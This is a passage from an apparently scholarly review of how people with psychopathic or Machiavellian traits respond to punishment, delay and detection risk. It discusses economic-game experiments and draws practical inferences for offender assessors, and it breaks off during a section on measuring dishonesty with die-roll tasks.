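Poor learning from punishment may not be specific to psychopathy. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (De Brito, Viding and colleagues, 2013) reports results from a passive avoidance task given to 17 violent offenders with psychopathy, 28 without it and 21 non-offenders. Both groups of offenders tended to make more avoidance errors than the non-offenders, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The size of the punishment made no difference. An assessor therefore shouldn't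 assume that an offender with a low PCL-R score will respond well to threats. However, *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* (2023) links callous and unemotional traits mainly to poor learning from punishments and losses, and less to poor learning from rewards. If that is right, a supervisor might do better to offer a person with these traits a reward for good conduct than to add another penalty.

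### Waiting for delayed rewards

A prudent person must also be willing to turn down a gain today for the sake of a job or a release date that pays off over months. Delay discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Psychologists measure it by offering people a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. They often describe the answers with the formula

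*V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*),

where *V* is what the reward is worth to the person today, *A* is its amount, *D* is the delay and *k* measures impatience. Someone who is indifferent between 50 now and 100 in 30 days has a *k* of 1/30 per day. For this person, 100 in 90 days is worth only 25 today.

Discounting can also weaken a sanction. Suppose this person discounts losses in the same way, and stealing 100 from the till would, if detected, lead to a dismissal costing them 400. If the dismissal came 90 days after the theft, the employee would treat it as a loss of only 100, and the chance of detection at which stealing stops being worthwhile would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. An owner who normally catches three thieves in ten would deter this employee by dismissing thieves immediately, but not by dismissing them three months later.

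Rosenberger, Pfabigan and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness norm violations in anti-social psychopathic offenders in a repeated trust game*, cite earlier evidence that psychopathic offenders prefer immediate rewards to delayed ones. Brain research gives some indirect support. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* (2020) describes work by Hosking and colleagues on the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system. In people with more psychopathic traits, its activity rose more with the value they placed on a reward and was less closely coordinated with activity in a frontal region involved in weighing up choices. People with weaker coordination between the two regions had more criminal convictions.

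However, a strong response to rewards is not the same as impatience, and the link with convictions does not show which caused which. Researchers also disagree about which traits matter. Hosking and colleagues tied their findings mainly to the interpersonal and emotional traits of Factor 1, while other studies in the same review point to the impulsive and antisocial traits of Factor 2. A cold and manipulative person may not be impatient.

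### Beliefs about getting caught

Someone can notice threats, learn from them and wait for rewards, and still offend because they think nobody will catch them. Blair (2006) describes psychopathic offenders as often committing impulsive, badly planned crimes in which they are likely to be caught. They may underestimate the risk, fail to consider it, or know it and think the crime is worth it. Better information about the risk would help only those who underestimate it. Because this description is based on offenders, it may exaggerate how careless people with these traits are in general.

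To separate these explanations, researchers need to ask offenders how likely they think punishment is, then check whether those who give higher estimates later commit fewer crimes. They need to do this separately for people with high and low psychopathic traits, because the same belief might restrain only one group. None of the learning experiments above does this. They measure responses to shocks, points and small sums of money, not what people expect to happen if they commit a burglary. In the national survey in Nagin's review, young men came to think jail more likely but did not clearly offend less, so stated beliefs may be an unreliable guide even in the general population. A prisoner may estimate the risk realistically and still not act on that knowledge.

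Some people do not know which of their actions brings punishment. In *Punishment insensitivity in humans is due to failures in instrumental contingency learning* (2021), members of the general public played a computer game with two ways to earn points. One of them sometimes brought on a spaceship that destroyed a fifth of the player's points. People who kept choosing it had typically failed to learn that it caused the loss. *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (2023) followed this up by telling players how the game worked. Of 404 people, about a quarter had already learned from experience to avoid the punished action. Nearly half avoided it only after the explanation, and the remaining quarter or so carried on even then. The players were not selected for psychopathic traits, so the proportions may not apply to a prison. But explaining exactly what will trigger a sanction takes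 little effort, and the assessor learns something useful if the person carries on regardless.

### What an assessor should check

An assessor should first find out which sanctions the person minds. Schmauk's results suggest that disapproval can have little effect on someone who will work to avoid losing money. But *Inverted Social Reward* (2014) found that people with strong interpersonal psychopathic traits, such as manipulativeness, seemed to find admiration especially motivating compared with money. Someone like this might ignore a supervisor's criticism and still be careful not to lose the respect of people they want to impress. Looking at which losses the person has made an effort to avoid is therefore better than assuming that a standard penalty will work.

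The delay before the sanction matters too. A parole officer who responds to a missed appointment the same day poses a different threat from a board that may consider the matter in three months, even if the board can impose a much harsher penalty. If the person has kept the rules only where the response was quick, their record is weak evidence of how they will behave when it is slow.

Finally, the assessor should ask whether the person behaved well when a tempting reward was available. A prisoner who had nothing to gain by breaking the rules has not faced the condition in which the psychopathic prisoners in Newman and Kosson's study did badly. The same applies to an employee who has never handled cash and is about to take charge of the till. If the new position brings temptation, an employer can build in a delay, for example by requiring a second signature for payments. A day's wait for a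 payment is very different from a five-second pause in a button-pressing task, but the second signature also makes detection more likely, so it should help even if the delay does not.

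## Testing single encounters with and without punishment

The learning tasks above had no victim. To find out why someone treats other people decently, researchers can offer the same chance to gain at another person's expense and vary whether that person has the power to punish. Two simple games make this comparison while changing very little else.

In the dictator game, a player receives some money and decides how much to give to someone else, who has to accept the decision. In the ultimatum game, the other person can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. A player who gives away half as a dictator must have a reason other than fear of the recipient. If a player gives nothing as a dictator but makes a fair offer in the ultimatum game, that is what we would expect from prudential compliance.

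We can learn little about motives from a fair ultimatum offer alone. Osumi and Ohira (2017), in *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, cite research in which about half of recipients refused offers of less than a fifth of the money. If the sum is 100, an offer of 15 would then leave the player with 42.50 on average, while an even split that everyone accepts leaves 50. An offer of 40 earns more on average than the even split only if more than five in six recipients accept it. A completely selfish player therefore has good reason to offer about half, so the useful measure is the difference between offers in the two games.

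Most people give more when the recipient can punish them for a low offer. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* (Kuper-Smith, Voulgaris and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which players gave away an average of 25% as dictators and 42% in the ultimatum game. So giving more under threat is not a sign of psychopathy. But if people with psychopathic traits are fair only out of prudence, the difference should be larger for them than for other people, because they should give less as dictators.

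### Offers made by prisoners

The best-known support for this prediction comes from a very small study, *Economic decision-making in psychopathy* (2010), in which Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman compared three groups of American prisoners. Two groups scored 30 or more on the PCL-R, one with low anxiety ("primary psychopaths") and one with higher anxiety ("secondary psychopaths"). The third scored 20 or less. According to Osumi and Ohira, the low-anxiety psychopathic men gave less as dictators than both other groups, but their ultimatum offers were about as fair as everyone else's. Rosenberger and colleagues report the same pattern from a later study of offenders by Mayer and colleagues (2019).

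Koenigs and colleagues had only six men in each psychopathic group and 22 in the comparison group. Six men are enough to reveal a large difference in the dictator game, but far too few to show that there was no difference in the ultimatum game. The result is consistent with the threat of refusal making these men fair, but also with the threat only narrowing the difference between the groups.

When the same prisoners played the recipient, the low-anxiety psychopathic men accepted fewer unfair offers than the other men did, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations*. Someone who refuses 20 out of 100 from a stranger they will never deal with again loses 20 and gains nothing. The review also describes a study by Radke and colleagues in which 18 psychopathic offenders responded to offers much as 18 non-offenders did. At least some people with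 strong psychopathic traits will give up money to punish someone who treats them unfairly, which a purely prudent person would not do in a single encounter.

Kuper-Smith and colleagues found no sign of the predicted gap. They tested 35 men in a Hamburg prison that provides therapy for sexual and violent offenders, using an imaginary €100. On average the men gave away 41% as dictators and 50% in the ultimatum game, far more than usual. PCL-R scores correlated only weakly with dictator offers (−.17), ultimatum offers (−.16) and the difference between them (−.06), and none of these correlations was statistically significant. However, a sample of 35 can reliably detect only correlations of about .4 or more, and just five of the men scored 25 or higher on the PCL-R.

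The experimenter also sat at the table while the men decided. He promised that therapists, guards and judges would not see their answers, but Kuper-Smith and colleagues suspect that some men were still thinking about parole or wanted to look generous. If they were right, the dictator game still carried the threat of a sanction, from the prison instead of the recipient. A prudent prisoner who doubted the promise would have been generous in both games, as most of these men were.

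### Offers made by students

Studies of students also conflict, although students have less to fear from an experimenter. In *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, Gillespie, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) asked 60 British students, 50 of them women, to divide £10 repeatedly. In both games, students who scored high on primary psychopathy made similar offers to those who scored low. They were playing for course credit, so they gained nothing by keeping more of the £10.

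In a much larger study, Osumi and Ohira asked 348 Japanese students how they would divide 1,000 yen with a stranger from their university, and again with a friend, under the rules of each game. Students with higher primary psychopathy scores on the Levenson questionnaire offered strangers less in both games. This goes against the idea that the threat of refusal makes callous people as fair as anyone else.

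The threat of refusal removed most of the difference between high and low scorers. For each extra point on the primary psychopathy scale, offers to a stranger fell by about 9 yen in the dictator game but only 3 yen in the ultimatum game. Osumi and Ohira's estimates imply that high scorers offered strangers about 158 yen more when refusal was possible, while low scorers offered about 87 yen more. High scorers responded more to the threat mainly because they offered less without it. Secondary psychopathy made no difference to how students responded.

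As dictators, high scorers also gave a friend about 129 yen more than a stranger, compared with 46 yen more for low scorers. Osumi and Ohira suggest that high scorers wanted to avoid trouble with someone they would meet again. This is plausible, but they may also have given more because they liked their friends, and the experiment cannot separate the two motives.

All of these choices were hypothetical, and each student answered all four versions in a row, so they could easily have guessed that they were supposed to respond to the change in rules. In a follow-up, *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal*, Osumi (2019) told 35 students that they were dividing real money with a real partner, although the partner did not exist. The students made 120 decisions, each about how to divide 10 yen, and in half of them the partner could refuse. When one option was to give the partner 0 or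 1 yen, they chose it about 60% of the time if the partner could not respond and 37% of the time if the partner could refuse.

Students with higher primary psychopathy scores made more of these very unfair offers in both conditions. The threat reduced such offers by about the same amount whatever a student's score, so this study does not confirm that callous people respond more strongly, or suggest that they respond less.

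Osumi also recorded skin responses. Under threat, low scorers reacted more strongly before a very unfair offer than before a fair one. High scorers showed no such rise, yet they cut back on unfair offers just as much. Even if Lykken was right that psychopathic people lack anxiety, a person may not need to feel anxious to take a threat into account. The students knew the rules, had six seconds to look at each pair of options, and could work out that an unfair offer might earn them nothing.

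### Machiavellianism and three ways of responding to a threat

If people are fair under threat because they calculate, Machiavellianism should matter at least as much as psychopathy. Spitzer, Fischbacher and colleagues (2007) tested this in *The Neural Signature of Social Norm Compliance* while scanning people's brains. A student received 100 units of money and chose how much to give to an anonymous partner. In some rounds, the partner could do nothing in response. In others, the partner could punish an unfair division by reducing the student's earnings.

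Scientific American's *Why the Brain Follows the Rules* describes the results for the 24 men who took part. On average, they gave away less than 10% when punishment was impossible and close to half when it was possible. Those with high Machiavellianism scores gave less than the others when they could not be punished, and were the best at avoiding punishment when they could be. They therefore raised their transfers more than the others did, and they earned the most overall. Ernst Fehr, the study's senior author, called them "socially intelligent, selfish people" in another Scientific American report.

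Spitzer and colleagues found that people who raised their transfers more under threat had more activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which earlier research had linked to processing threats, also correlated strongly with Machiavellianism. This suggests that the more Machiavellian students were paying close attention to the threat.

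Two dozen men are a weak basis for a claim about personality, and a larger study with a similar game did not bear it out. *Neural signatures of different behavioral types in fairness norm compliance* (2018) tested 184 students in Basel. Each divided 100 units with a new partner in every round, four times with no possibility of punishment and four times with it. In the punishment rounds both players received 25 extra units, and each unit that the partner spent on punishment cost the student five. A student who kept everything could therefore lose all 125. A statistical method that groups people by similar behaviour divided the students into three types:

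| Type | Share of students | Given when safe | Given under threat | Average earnings (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary compliers | 14% | 29.8 | 45.4 | 18.82 |
| Sanction-based compliers | 57% | 2.4 | 43.2 | 22.20 |
| Non-compliers | 29% | 4.2 | 21.5 | 18.58 |

The sanction-based compliers, who were the majority, come close to pure prudential compliance. They kept almost everything when there was no threat of punishment, shared almost equally when there was, and made the most money. But the three types had similar Machiavellianism scores. Either Spitzer and colleagues' finding was partly due to chance, or it holds only for the size of the change and disappears when people are sorted into types. An employer could not have used a Machiavellianism questionnaire to identify the sanction-based compliers in this sample.

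The names of the types also oversimplify. Voluntary compliers gave 50% more under threat, so some of their fairness was prudent too. Non-compliers gave five times as much under threat, but still too little to escape punishment. They earned about 16% less than the sanction-based compliers, so they look more like people who pursue their own interests badly than like hardened egoists.

Self-control may explain the difference. Non-compliers had less resting activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex than sanction-based compliers. In a separate task, they also showed a weaker brain signal when stopping themselves from pressing a button. The researchers did not measure psychopathic traits, but their result suggests that a callous person with good self-control would behave like a sanction-based complier, and a callous, impulsive person more like a non-complier. If so, the lifestyle and antisocial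 traits of Factor 2 would make a threat less effective, while the coldness of Factor 1 would mainly affect behavior once the threat is gone.

Hilbig, Zettler and Heydasch (2012) found a similar contrast in *Personality, Punishment and Public Goods*, using a trait called honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. In a public goods game, players choose how much of their own money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter increases and divides equally among them. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by holding back. People low in honesty-humility contributed more when the rules allowed punishment, while those high in the trait cooperated whether or not punishment was possible. Low honesty-humility differs from psychopathy, but it too seems to go with conduct that depends on sanctions.

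All these comparisons are also hard to interpret because giving the recipient the power to punish makes selfishness riskier and changes the recipient's standing. Scientific American suggests that players may then think it less acceptable to keep everything. Some of the extra giving could reflect a changed view of fairness, although this seems unlikely to account for a jump from 2 units to 43.

### The prisoner's dilemma played once

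In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, nobody can retaliate afterwards, so someone who cooperates only out of prudence should defect. But defection is harder to interpret than a selfish offer in a dictator game, because a player may also defect for protection if they expect to be exploited.

According to Balafoutas and colleagues, Curry and colleagues (2011) found that people who scored higher for Machiavellian egocentricity, a subscale of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, were less likely to cooperate in such games. Because this finding concerns the selfish part of the inventory, it gives no reason to expect people who score high only for fearlessness or social confidence to defect.

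Gervais and colleagues (2013) studied whom people defect on, using an experiment described in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013). In it, 105 American students who had never met talked in groups of three for ten minutes. Each student then played an unannounced prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. A student could keep $3 or pass it on, in which case the other person received $6. Keeping the money always left the student $3 better off. One person in each group received a random payment so that nobody could work out who had done what.

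The students cooperated in 66% of their decisions. Those with high primary psychopathy scores also cooperated at times, but they were less likely to do so if their partner had often interrupted them or if the two had not found anything in common, such as a shared acquaintance or subject of study. Gervais and colleagues concluded that people with these traits defect selectively, on partners who seem of little value to them.

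If that is right, the traits lead people to look after relationships that might benefit them, which is a kind of prudence. But the game itself offered no such benefit, since choices were confidential. Someone considering only their own gain would have kept the money from everyone. Perhaps these students were following a habit that serves them well on a campus where people do meet again, or perhaps being interrupted annoyed them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that someone with these traits may treat one stranger well and another badly under the same rules. Good references from useful contacts may therefore be a poor guide to how a person treats everyone else.

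Talking to the person may not help much. Manson and colleagues asked the students to guess what their conversation partners had done, and the guesses were no better than chance. People who watched a video of the conversation did little better. The most accurate had not known in advance that they would have to judge anybody, and even they were reliably accurate only about people of the opposite sex.

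Balafoutas and colleagues ran the game with real money and 105 inmates of two Greek prisons. When paired with another inmate, 55% cooperated. Defectors scored higher than cooperators on both Levenson scales, averaging 37.9 versus 33.1 on the primary scale and 24.1 versus 21.7 on the secondary scale. Only about 80 of the men had usable scores on each scale.

Another of their games comes closer to the dictator game. One inmate could trust another with money, and the second man could then split €40 equally or keep €35 and leave the first man €5. About two-thirds split it equally. The men who kept the €35 averaged 41.2 for primary psychopathy, compared with 33.2 for those who shared, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the secondary scale. The second man did not have to guess what the first would do, so fear of exploitation cannot explain keeping the money. But only 13 of the men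 who kept the money had psychopathy scores.

In the Hamburg prison, by contrast, Kuper-Smith and colleagues found no link between PCL-R scores and cooperation in four one-shot games, including a prisoner's dilemma. Only 24 men completed these games. A quarter of them did not cooperate even in a game where cooperating was clearly best for both players, so some had probably not understood the rules. The Greek result is more convincing because the money was real and the sample was larger, though the Greek inmates also seemed to doubt that the researchers were independent of the prison.

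### What an assessor can infer

On balance, these games suggest that people with callous, manipulative traits, as a group, tend to take more when the other person cannot respond, and that most of them take less when that person can. A credible, immediate threat from a supervisor may therefore influence them. It is less certain that removing the threat changes their behaviour more than other people's. Osumi and Ohira found that it did, but only with imaginary money, and Osumi did not find this difference when students believed the money was real.

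The link is also too weak to predict what one person will do. In Osumi and Ohira's data, a student whose primary psychopathy score was one standard deviation above average offered a stranger about 54 yen less when playing the dictator. The standard deviation of those offers was 207 yen, so most of the variation among students was unrelated to this trait. In Basel, most ordinary students were fair only under threat. A parole board may learn that a prisoner behaves better when others can punish him, but the same is true of most people.

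The small stakes also limit what the results can show. Someone who passes up $3 out of mild goodwill may not pass up $30,000. The threatened penalties were small too, and a person who would risk losing 10 yen may be careful about risking a job.

People who know that a researcher may see their choices have a reason to look generous, while few have a reason to look selfish. Generosity is therefore weak evidence of concern for others, especially in a prisoner who hopes for parole. An assessor can give more weight to a selfish choice made in front of an observer than to a generous one, after checking that the person understood the rules.

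For better evidence than a game can provide, an assessor should look for real situations that resemble the dictator game, in which the person controlled something that someone else needed and the other party had no way to complain. A new cellmate, a junior colleague or an elderly relative may know more about how the person behaves in these situations than a supervisor does. The assessor should ask them in confidence, because a person who learns that they are reporting can no longer expect to treat them badly without consequences.

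## Testing cooperation in repeated encounters

People who cooperate only out of prudence should do so more readily with a partner they will meet again, because that partner can retaliate. The callous students in Gervais and colleagues' study seemed to favour useful partners even in a one-shot game, but in a repeated game the players do deal with each other again.

Most of the experiments below put everyone into the same repeated game and checked whether people with stronger psychopathic traits defected more. If fear of retaliation can fully replace a conscience, they should defect no more than others. The best test would take away the partner's power to retaliate halfway through and see whose behavior changed, but none of the experiments did that.

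### Widom's result and a partner who never retaliates

In *When do psychopathic traits affect cooperative behaviour?*, Testori, Kempf and colleagues describe a study by Widom (1976) in which 32 psychopathic men played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with and without the chance to communicate. Men high in primary and secondary psychopathy were no more likely to defect than men low in them. Widom concluded that psychopaths can cooperate and can predict what another person will do.

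The threat of retaliation may not be the reason, however. A few years earlier, Gluck (1972), in *Egocentricity, delay of gratification, and risk taking in sociopaths*, had run a similar game in which the partner always cooperated, whatever the player did. Cooperating earned 10 cents a round and exploiting the partner earned 15. Gluck compared 70 reformatory inmates, chosen by their scores on a personality questionnaire, with 35 high-school students. The inmates exploited the partner slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. If only the threat of retaliation held such men back, they should have exploited the partner far more than the students did once they noticed that the partner never retaliated.

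Gluck's students may have been fairly selfish themselves, and the inmates may have doubted the promise that nobody would report their choices to the reformatory. Gluck also offered everyone a choice between taking their earnings at once and waiting a week for an extra dollar. The inmates with low anxiety, whom Gluck called primary sociopaths, waited about as often as the students. The more anxious inmates waited less often. So at least some of these men had the patience that prudent cooperation needs.

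### Breaking off a profitable arrangement

Later studies were less reassuring. Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, scanned the brains of 15 men and 15 women from an American university during two games of 20 rounds. The players had met their supposed partners, but a computer made the partners' choices. The computer used a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. This version always returned cooperation but punished a defection only 67% of the time.

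Across all 30 players, psychopathy scores were not significantly linked to how often people cooperated. Among the men, those with higher Levenson scores cooperated less (*r* = −.58) and were less likely to keep cooperating after a round of mutual cooperation (*r* = −.64). They then cooperated more often in rounds when the partner was retaliating. Rilling and colleagues think that breaking off cooperation usually loses more in the long run than it gains. If so, these men were not being prudent, since they could see the threat of retaliation and still gave up a profitable arrangement.

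Fifteen men is a very small sample, though, and the researchers calculated 108 correlations between questionnaire scores and behaviour. All the significant ones involved the Levenson scale. The players also completed a short form of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, but their scores on it did not predict how they played.

The scans suggest that high and low scorers may cooperate for different reasons. When they cooperated, low scorers had relatively more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps emotions guide decisions, and high scorers had relatively more in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports deliberate control. Rilling and colleagues suggest that low scorers feel drawn to cooperate, while high scorers may reason their way to it, which would fit prudential compliance. But they point out that high scorers could be making an effort to do what they think is right.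 We can't tell which explanation is correct from activity in a brain region. The orbitofrontal difference also appeared only with partners the researchers had assigned to the player's own group.

### When the partner overlooks a first offence

Mokros and colleagues (2008) compared 24 psychopathic men from a high-security psychiatric hospital with 24 men from the general population. According to Balbuena and colleagues, the computer opponent played tit-for-two-tats, retaliating only after two defections in a row. The patients defected more often than the other men and came out ahead of their opponent. Rosenberger and colleagues say they did so by manipulating the opponent into expecting cooperation, though it was a computer program and had no expectations to manipulate.

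A simpler explanation is that defection can be profitable against this opponent. In the version that researchers at Southampton later used, both players earn a 30% profit if they cooperate and 20% if they defect, while a lone defector earns 40% and the cooperator 10%. Someone who defects every second round never triggers retaliation and averages 35%, against 30% for someone who always cooperates. Alternating earns more than constant cooperation under any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. A purely prudent player who has worked out the rule should therefore defect every second round, so the patients' extra defections could reflect good calculation. A parole officer who ignores isolated missed appointments gives a client the same opportunity.

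Most players do not seem to work this out. In *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Testori, Harris and colleagues (2019) had 192 people play 30 rounds online against a program playing tit-for-two-tats, and told half of them that the opponent was human. Constant defection fitted the play of more than half of the players better than any other strategy the researchers considered. The researchers call it the optimal strategy, but against this program it would average only about 21%.

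People who scored higher for fearless dominance cooperated slightly less (*r* = −.17, or about 3% of the variation). Self-centred impulsivity made no difference. Testori and colleagues suggest that fearless players worried less about retaliation and so risked defecting more often. That is plausible, but players received £2 whatever their score, so retaliation could only lose them points.

In the experiment by Testori, Kempf and colleagues, players' earnings did depend on their score. The 314 players earned €0.10 a point over 15 rounds against the same strategy. Neither boldness, meanness nor disinhibition predicted how much people cooperated overall, but more disinhibited players were less consistent and more often defected after a round in which they had cooperated. Everyone was told that the opponent was human, but 165 players did not believe it at all. The researchers see this as a weakness,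 since personality may matter less against a machine. It is partly an advantage for studying prudence, because few people are likely to feel guilty about cheating a program. Players with callous traits cooperated about as much as everyone else in a game where kindness probably had little influence.

Baggio's *The Influence of Opponent Strategy and Psychopathic Traits on Point Gains* came closest to varying the threat of retaliation. 177 students played long games against computer opponents that ranged from very harsh to very lenient. Students cooperated less with harsher opponents, whereas they should have cooperated more if retaliation is what makes people cooperate. They also scored fewer points against harsher opponents. Perhaps cooperation is hard to restore with a partner who punishes every lapse. Psychopathic traits did not alter how students responded to harshness or leniency.

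Balbuena and colleagues describe a 2022 article by Baggio and Stephen Benning differently, saying it showed that fearless dominance helps players against forgiving opponents but loses them points against harsh ones. Since the two accounts conflict, it would be unwise to conclude that bold people are especially responsive to a tough partner.

### Violent offenders in a trust game

In all these games, both players choose at the same time. Rosenberger and colleagues instead used a trust game, in which one player responds to what the other has done. They tested 25 violent offenders from a Viennese prison for mentally disordered offenders, whose PCL-R scores averaged 20 and ranged from 8 to 32. The comparison group was 23 men of similar age, education and intelligence from the community.

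Each man played 20 rounds with the same partner. In every round the partner, called the investor, had 20 units of money and could send some of it to the participant. The experimenter tripled the amount, and the participant decided how much to send back. If the investor sent 10, for example, the participant received 30, and returning 10 left both with 20. A program set the investments in advance, on a pattern similar to tit-for-tat, but the participants thought the investor was a man sitting behind a screen.

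The offenders made fair returns in 12.6% of rounds and the other men in 22%. Rosenberger and colleagues had expected the cold, manipulative traits of Factor 1 to explain unfairness, but Factor 2 did. Each extra Factor 2 point multiplied the odds of a fair return by 0.88. When the researchers split the offenders at the median Factor 2 score, the upper half were fair in 7.5% of rounds and the lower half in 19%. Each extra Factor 1 point multiplied the odds by 0.95, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.10. With only 25 men, the study cannot rule out a real Factor 1 effect.

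The researchers counted a return as fair only if it left both players with exactly the same amount for the round, so an unfair return could benefit either player. If the investor sent all 20 units, for example, the participant had to return 30, and both 29 and 31 counted as unfair. Offenders with high Factor 2 scores made both kinds of unfair return. When they kept the larger share, they returned less than other offenders did, but they most often returned so much that the investor came out ahead.

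Being unfair did not earn them more money either. The offenders earned an average of 357 units and the other men 348, about €7 each, and neither factor predicted earnings. Rosenberger and colleagues suggest that the generous returns may have been part of a manipulative strategy, but if that strategy had worked, the men using it should have finished with more money. It seems more likely that impulsive men made erratic returns or did not bother to work out an equal split. The offenders had stronger skin responses than the other men before keeping the larger share, but this was unrelated to their PCL-R scores.

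The comparison slightly favors the community group because the researchers excluded two of its men for never returning anything. Including them would lower the group's figure only to about 20%.

### Forty rounds between students

In most of these experiments the partner was a computer, but Balbuena and colleagues had real people play each other. They gave the Levenson questionnaire to 448 male students and recruited 31 from the top quarter of scores and 29 from the bottom quarter. Each student played 40 rounds with one partner. Nine pairs had two high scorers, eight had two low scorers and thirteen had one of each.

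High scorers were not significantly more likely to defect than low scorers (odds ratio 1.35, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 2.47). Their true odds of defecting could be a quarter lower or more than twice as high, so this result does not show that the groups were the same. The partner's previous move was a better predictor. If the partner had defected, the odds of defecting in the next round were 2.34 times as high.

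The groups did differ in how they treated a partner who had defected. High scorers defected in response 78% of the time and low scorers 68%, which Balbuena and colleagues call retaliatory defection. The rates of unprovoked defection, meaning defection in the opening round or after the partner had cooperated, were 42% for high scorers and 45% for low scorers. Balbuena and colleagues argue that people with psychopathic traits may promote cooperation because others learn not to provoke them.

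The difference in retaliation calls for caution. The significance test treated every round as separate evidence, although the same 60 students made all the choices, each reacting to a partner. Some "retaliation" may also have been self-protection by students who expected another defection. The unprovoked defections are ambiguous too, because some students may have been taking turns exploiting each other, which in this game earns two players as much as always cooperating.

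We can check whether the retaliation was harsh enough to deter anyone by comparing what a partner would earn from always cooperating and from always defecting. The table shows these earnings per round, after the first, calculated from the game's payoffs (5, 2.5, 1 and 0). It includes two computer strategies the researchers also studied, strict tit-for-tat and a laxer version called Prodigal tit-for-tat.

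| Player | Defects after cooperation | Defects after defection | A constant cooperator earns | A constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 45% | 68% | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| High scorers | 42% | 78% | 1.45 | 1.88 |
| Strict tit-for-tat | 0% | 100% | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Prodigal tit-for-tat | 15% | 85% | 2.13 | 1.60 |

Constant defection beats constant cooperation against both groups of students, though the high scorers' harsher retaliation cuts the advantage by about half. These students punished defection fairly reliably, but they also defected against cooperative partners so often that cooperating with them was hardly worthwhile. Strict tit-for-tat deters defection because it rewards cooperation as reliably as it punishes defection.

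The stakes were also tiny. A point was worth one cent, so two players who cooperated in all 40 rounds would each have earned a dollar on top of a fixed five-dollar payment. High and low scorers earned almost the same totals, 73.5 and 74 points.

### Why strict tit-for-tat won and the laxer version lost

Balbuena and colleagues then used the percentages in the table to program a simulated population. At the start, 90% of it played like the low scorers, 5% like the high scorers and 5% by strict tit-for-tat. Strategies that earned more than average became more common in the next generation, and the others became less common. Strict tit-for-tat took over in all 50 runs. When Prodigal tit-for-tat replaced strict tit-for-tat, the high scorers' strategy took over in all 50.

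Strict tit-for-tat won because of what its players earned with each other, not by beating other strategies. Over 40 rounds it earned 78 points against low scorers and 74 against high scorers, slightly less than the high scorers' strategy earned against the same opponents. But two tit-for-tat players never defect on each other, so they earn 100 points each, whereas two high scorers earn only 75 each. Prodigal players sometimes defect without provocation, which sets off retaliation even when they play each other and reduces their earnings in those games to 86. This was not enough to make up for their losses to the other strategies, although their total over the three pairings was only two points below that of the high scorers' strategy.

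However, tit-for-tat's victory seems to depend on the questionable assumption that players meet every strategy equally often. The researchers make this assumption when they explain their results by adding up what a strategy earns in each pairing. In a population where tit-for-tat players make up 5%, they would rarely meet each other. If meetings depended on population shares, the published payoffs would give tit-for-tat 78.9 points at the start, low scorers 79.8 and high scorers 80.6, so tit-for-tat's share would shrink. Tit-for-tat players would need to make up about 12% of the population to earn more than both other groups. A few strict reciprocators among many unreliable people may therefore do badly unless they can find each other.

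### What repetition changes, and for whom

Whether a person cooperates can depend as much on the people around them as on their own traits. In *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019) arranged 190 students in rings, each linked to two neighbours for 50 rounds. A student could either give up 10 points per neighbour so that each neighbour received 60, or do nothing. In groups where about half the students had relatively high psychopathy scores, the odds of cooperating were roughly 0.4 times those in groups with none. Groups in which a fifth had high scores did not differ significantly from those with none.

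The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for each student's own traits, and Testori concludes in *Cooperation and psychopathy* (2019), a doctoral thesis, that such groups make their members less cooperative, whatever each member's own score. The rules probably contributed, since students had to treat both neighbours alike and anyone who retaliated against one also punished the other. A prisoner's record on a calm wing may therefore be a poor guide to how he will behave among people who exploit him, even if his own motives stay the same.

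Repeated dealings give someone a reason to behave only if good and bad conduct lead to clearly different results. A supervisor who finds fault whatever the person does removes that reason, and so does one who overlooks first offences. It would be better to respond to the first breach and to reliably give the promised benefit when the person keeps the rules.

The studies disagree about who is least likely to respond to such a system. Results from Rosenberger and colleagues' offenders and from the players in the 15-round online game suggest that it is people with poor impulse control. But among the men in Rilling and colleagues' study, callous and manipulative traits were associated with breaking off cooperation. An assessor can look for this directly by asking how the person's earlier jobs, friendships and business arrangements ended. Someone who has repeatedly wrecked arrangements that benefited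 them has not been acting prudently, and the prospect of losing another may not restrain them.

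## Testing for cheating when detection seems unlikely

In most of the games so far, the other player could see what they had received, but the victim of a false expenses claim or a theft from an uncounted till may never know about it. People who keep rules only out of prudence can be expected to cheat when the risk of getting caught seems low and stop when it seems high. Someone who cheats just as much when the risk is high is not being prudent, and an assessor cannot rely on threats to restrain them.

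### Estimating how many people lied

Many researchers measure dishonesty with a die. Each participant rolls it where the researcher can't see, and anyone who reports a particular number, say a four, receives some money. A person who rolled a two can therefore safely claim the money. No single claim proves a lie, because about one person in six will have rolled a four.

The researcher can still estimate how many people lied. Let *q* be the chance of a real win and *d* the proportion of people prepared to lie. Those people report a win whatever they roll, and the others report one only if they roll it, so

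share reporting a win = *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*.

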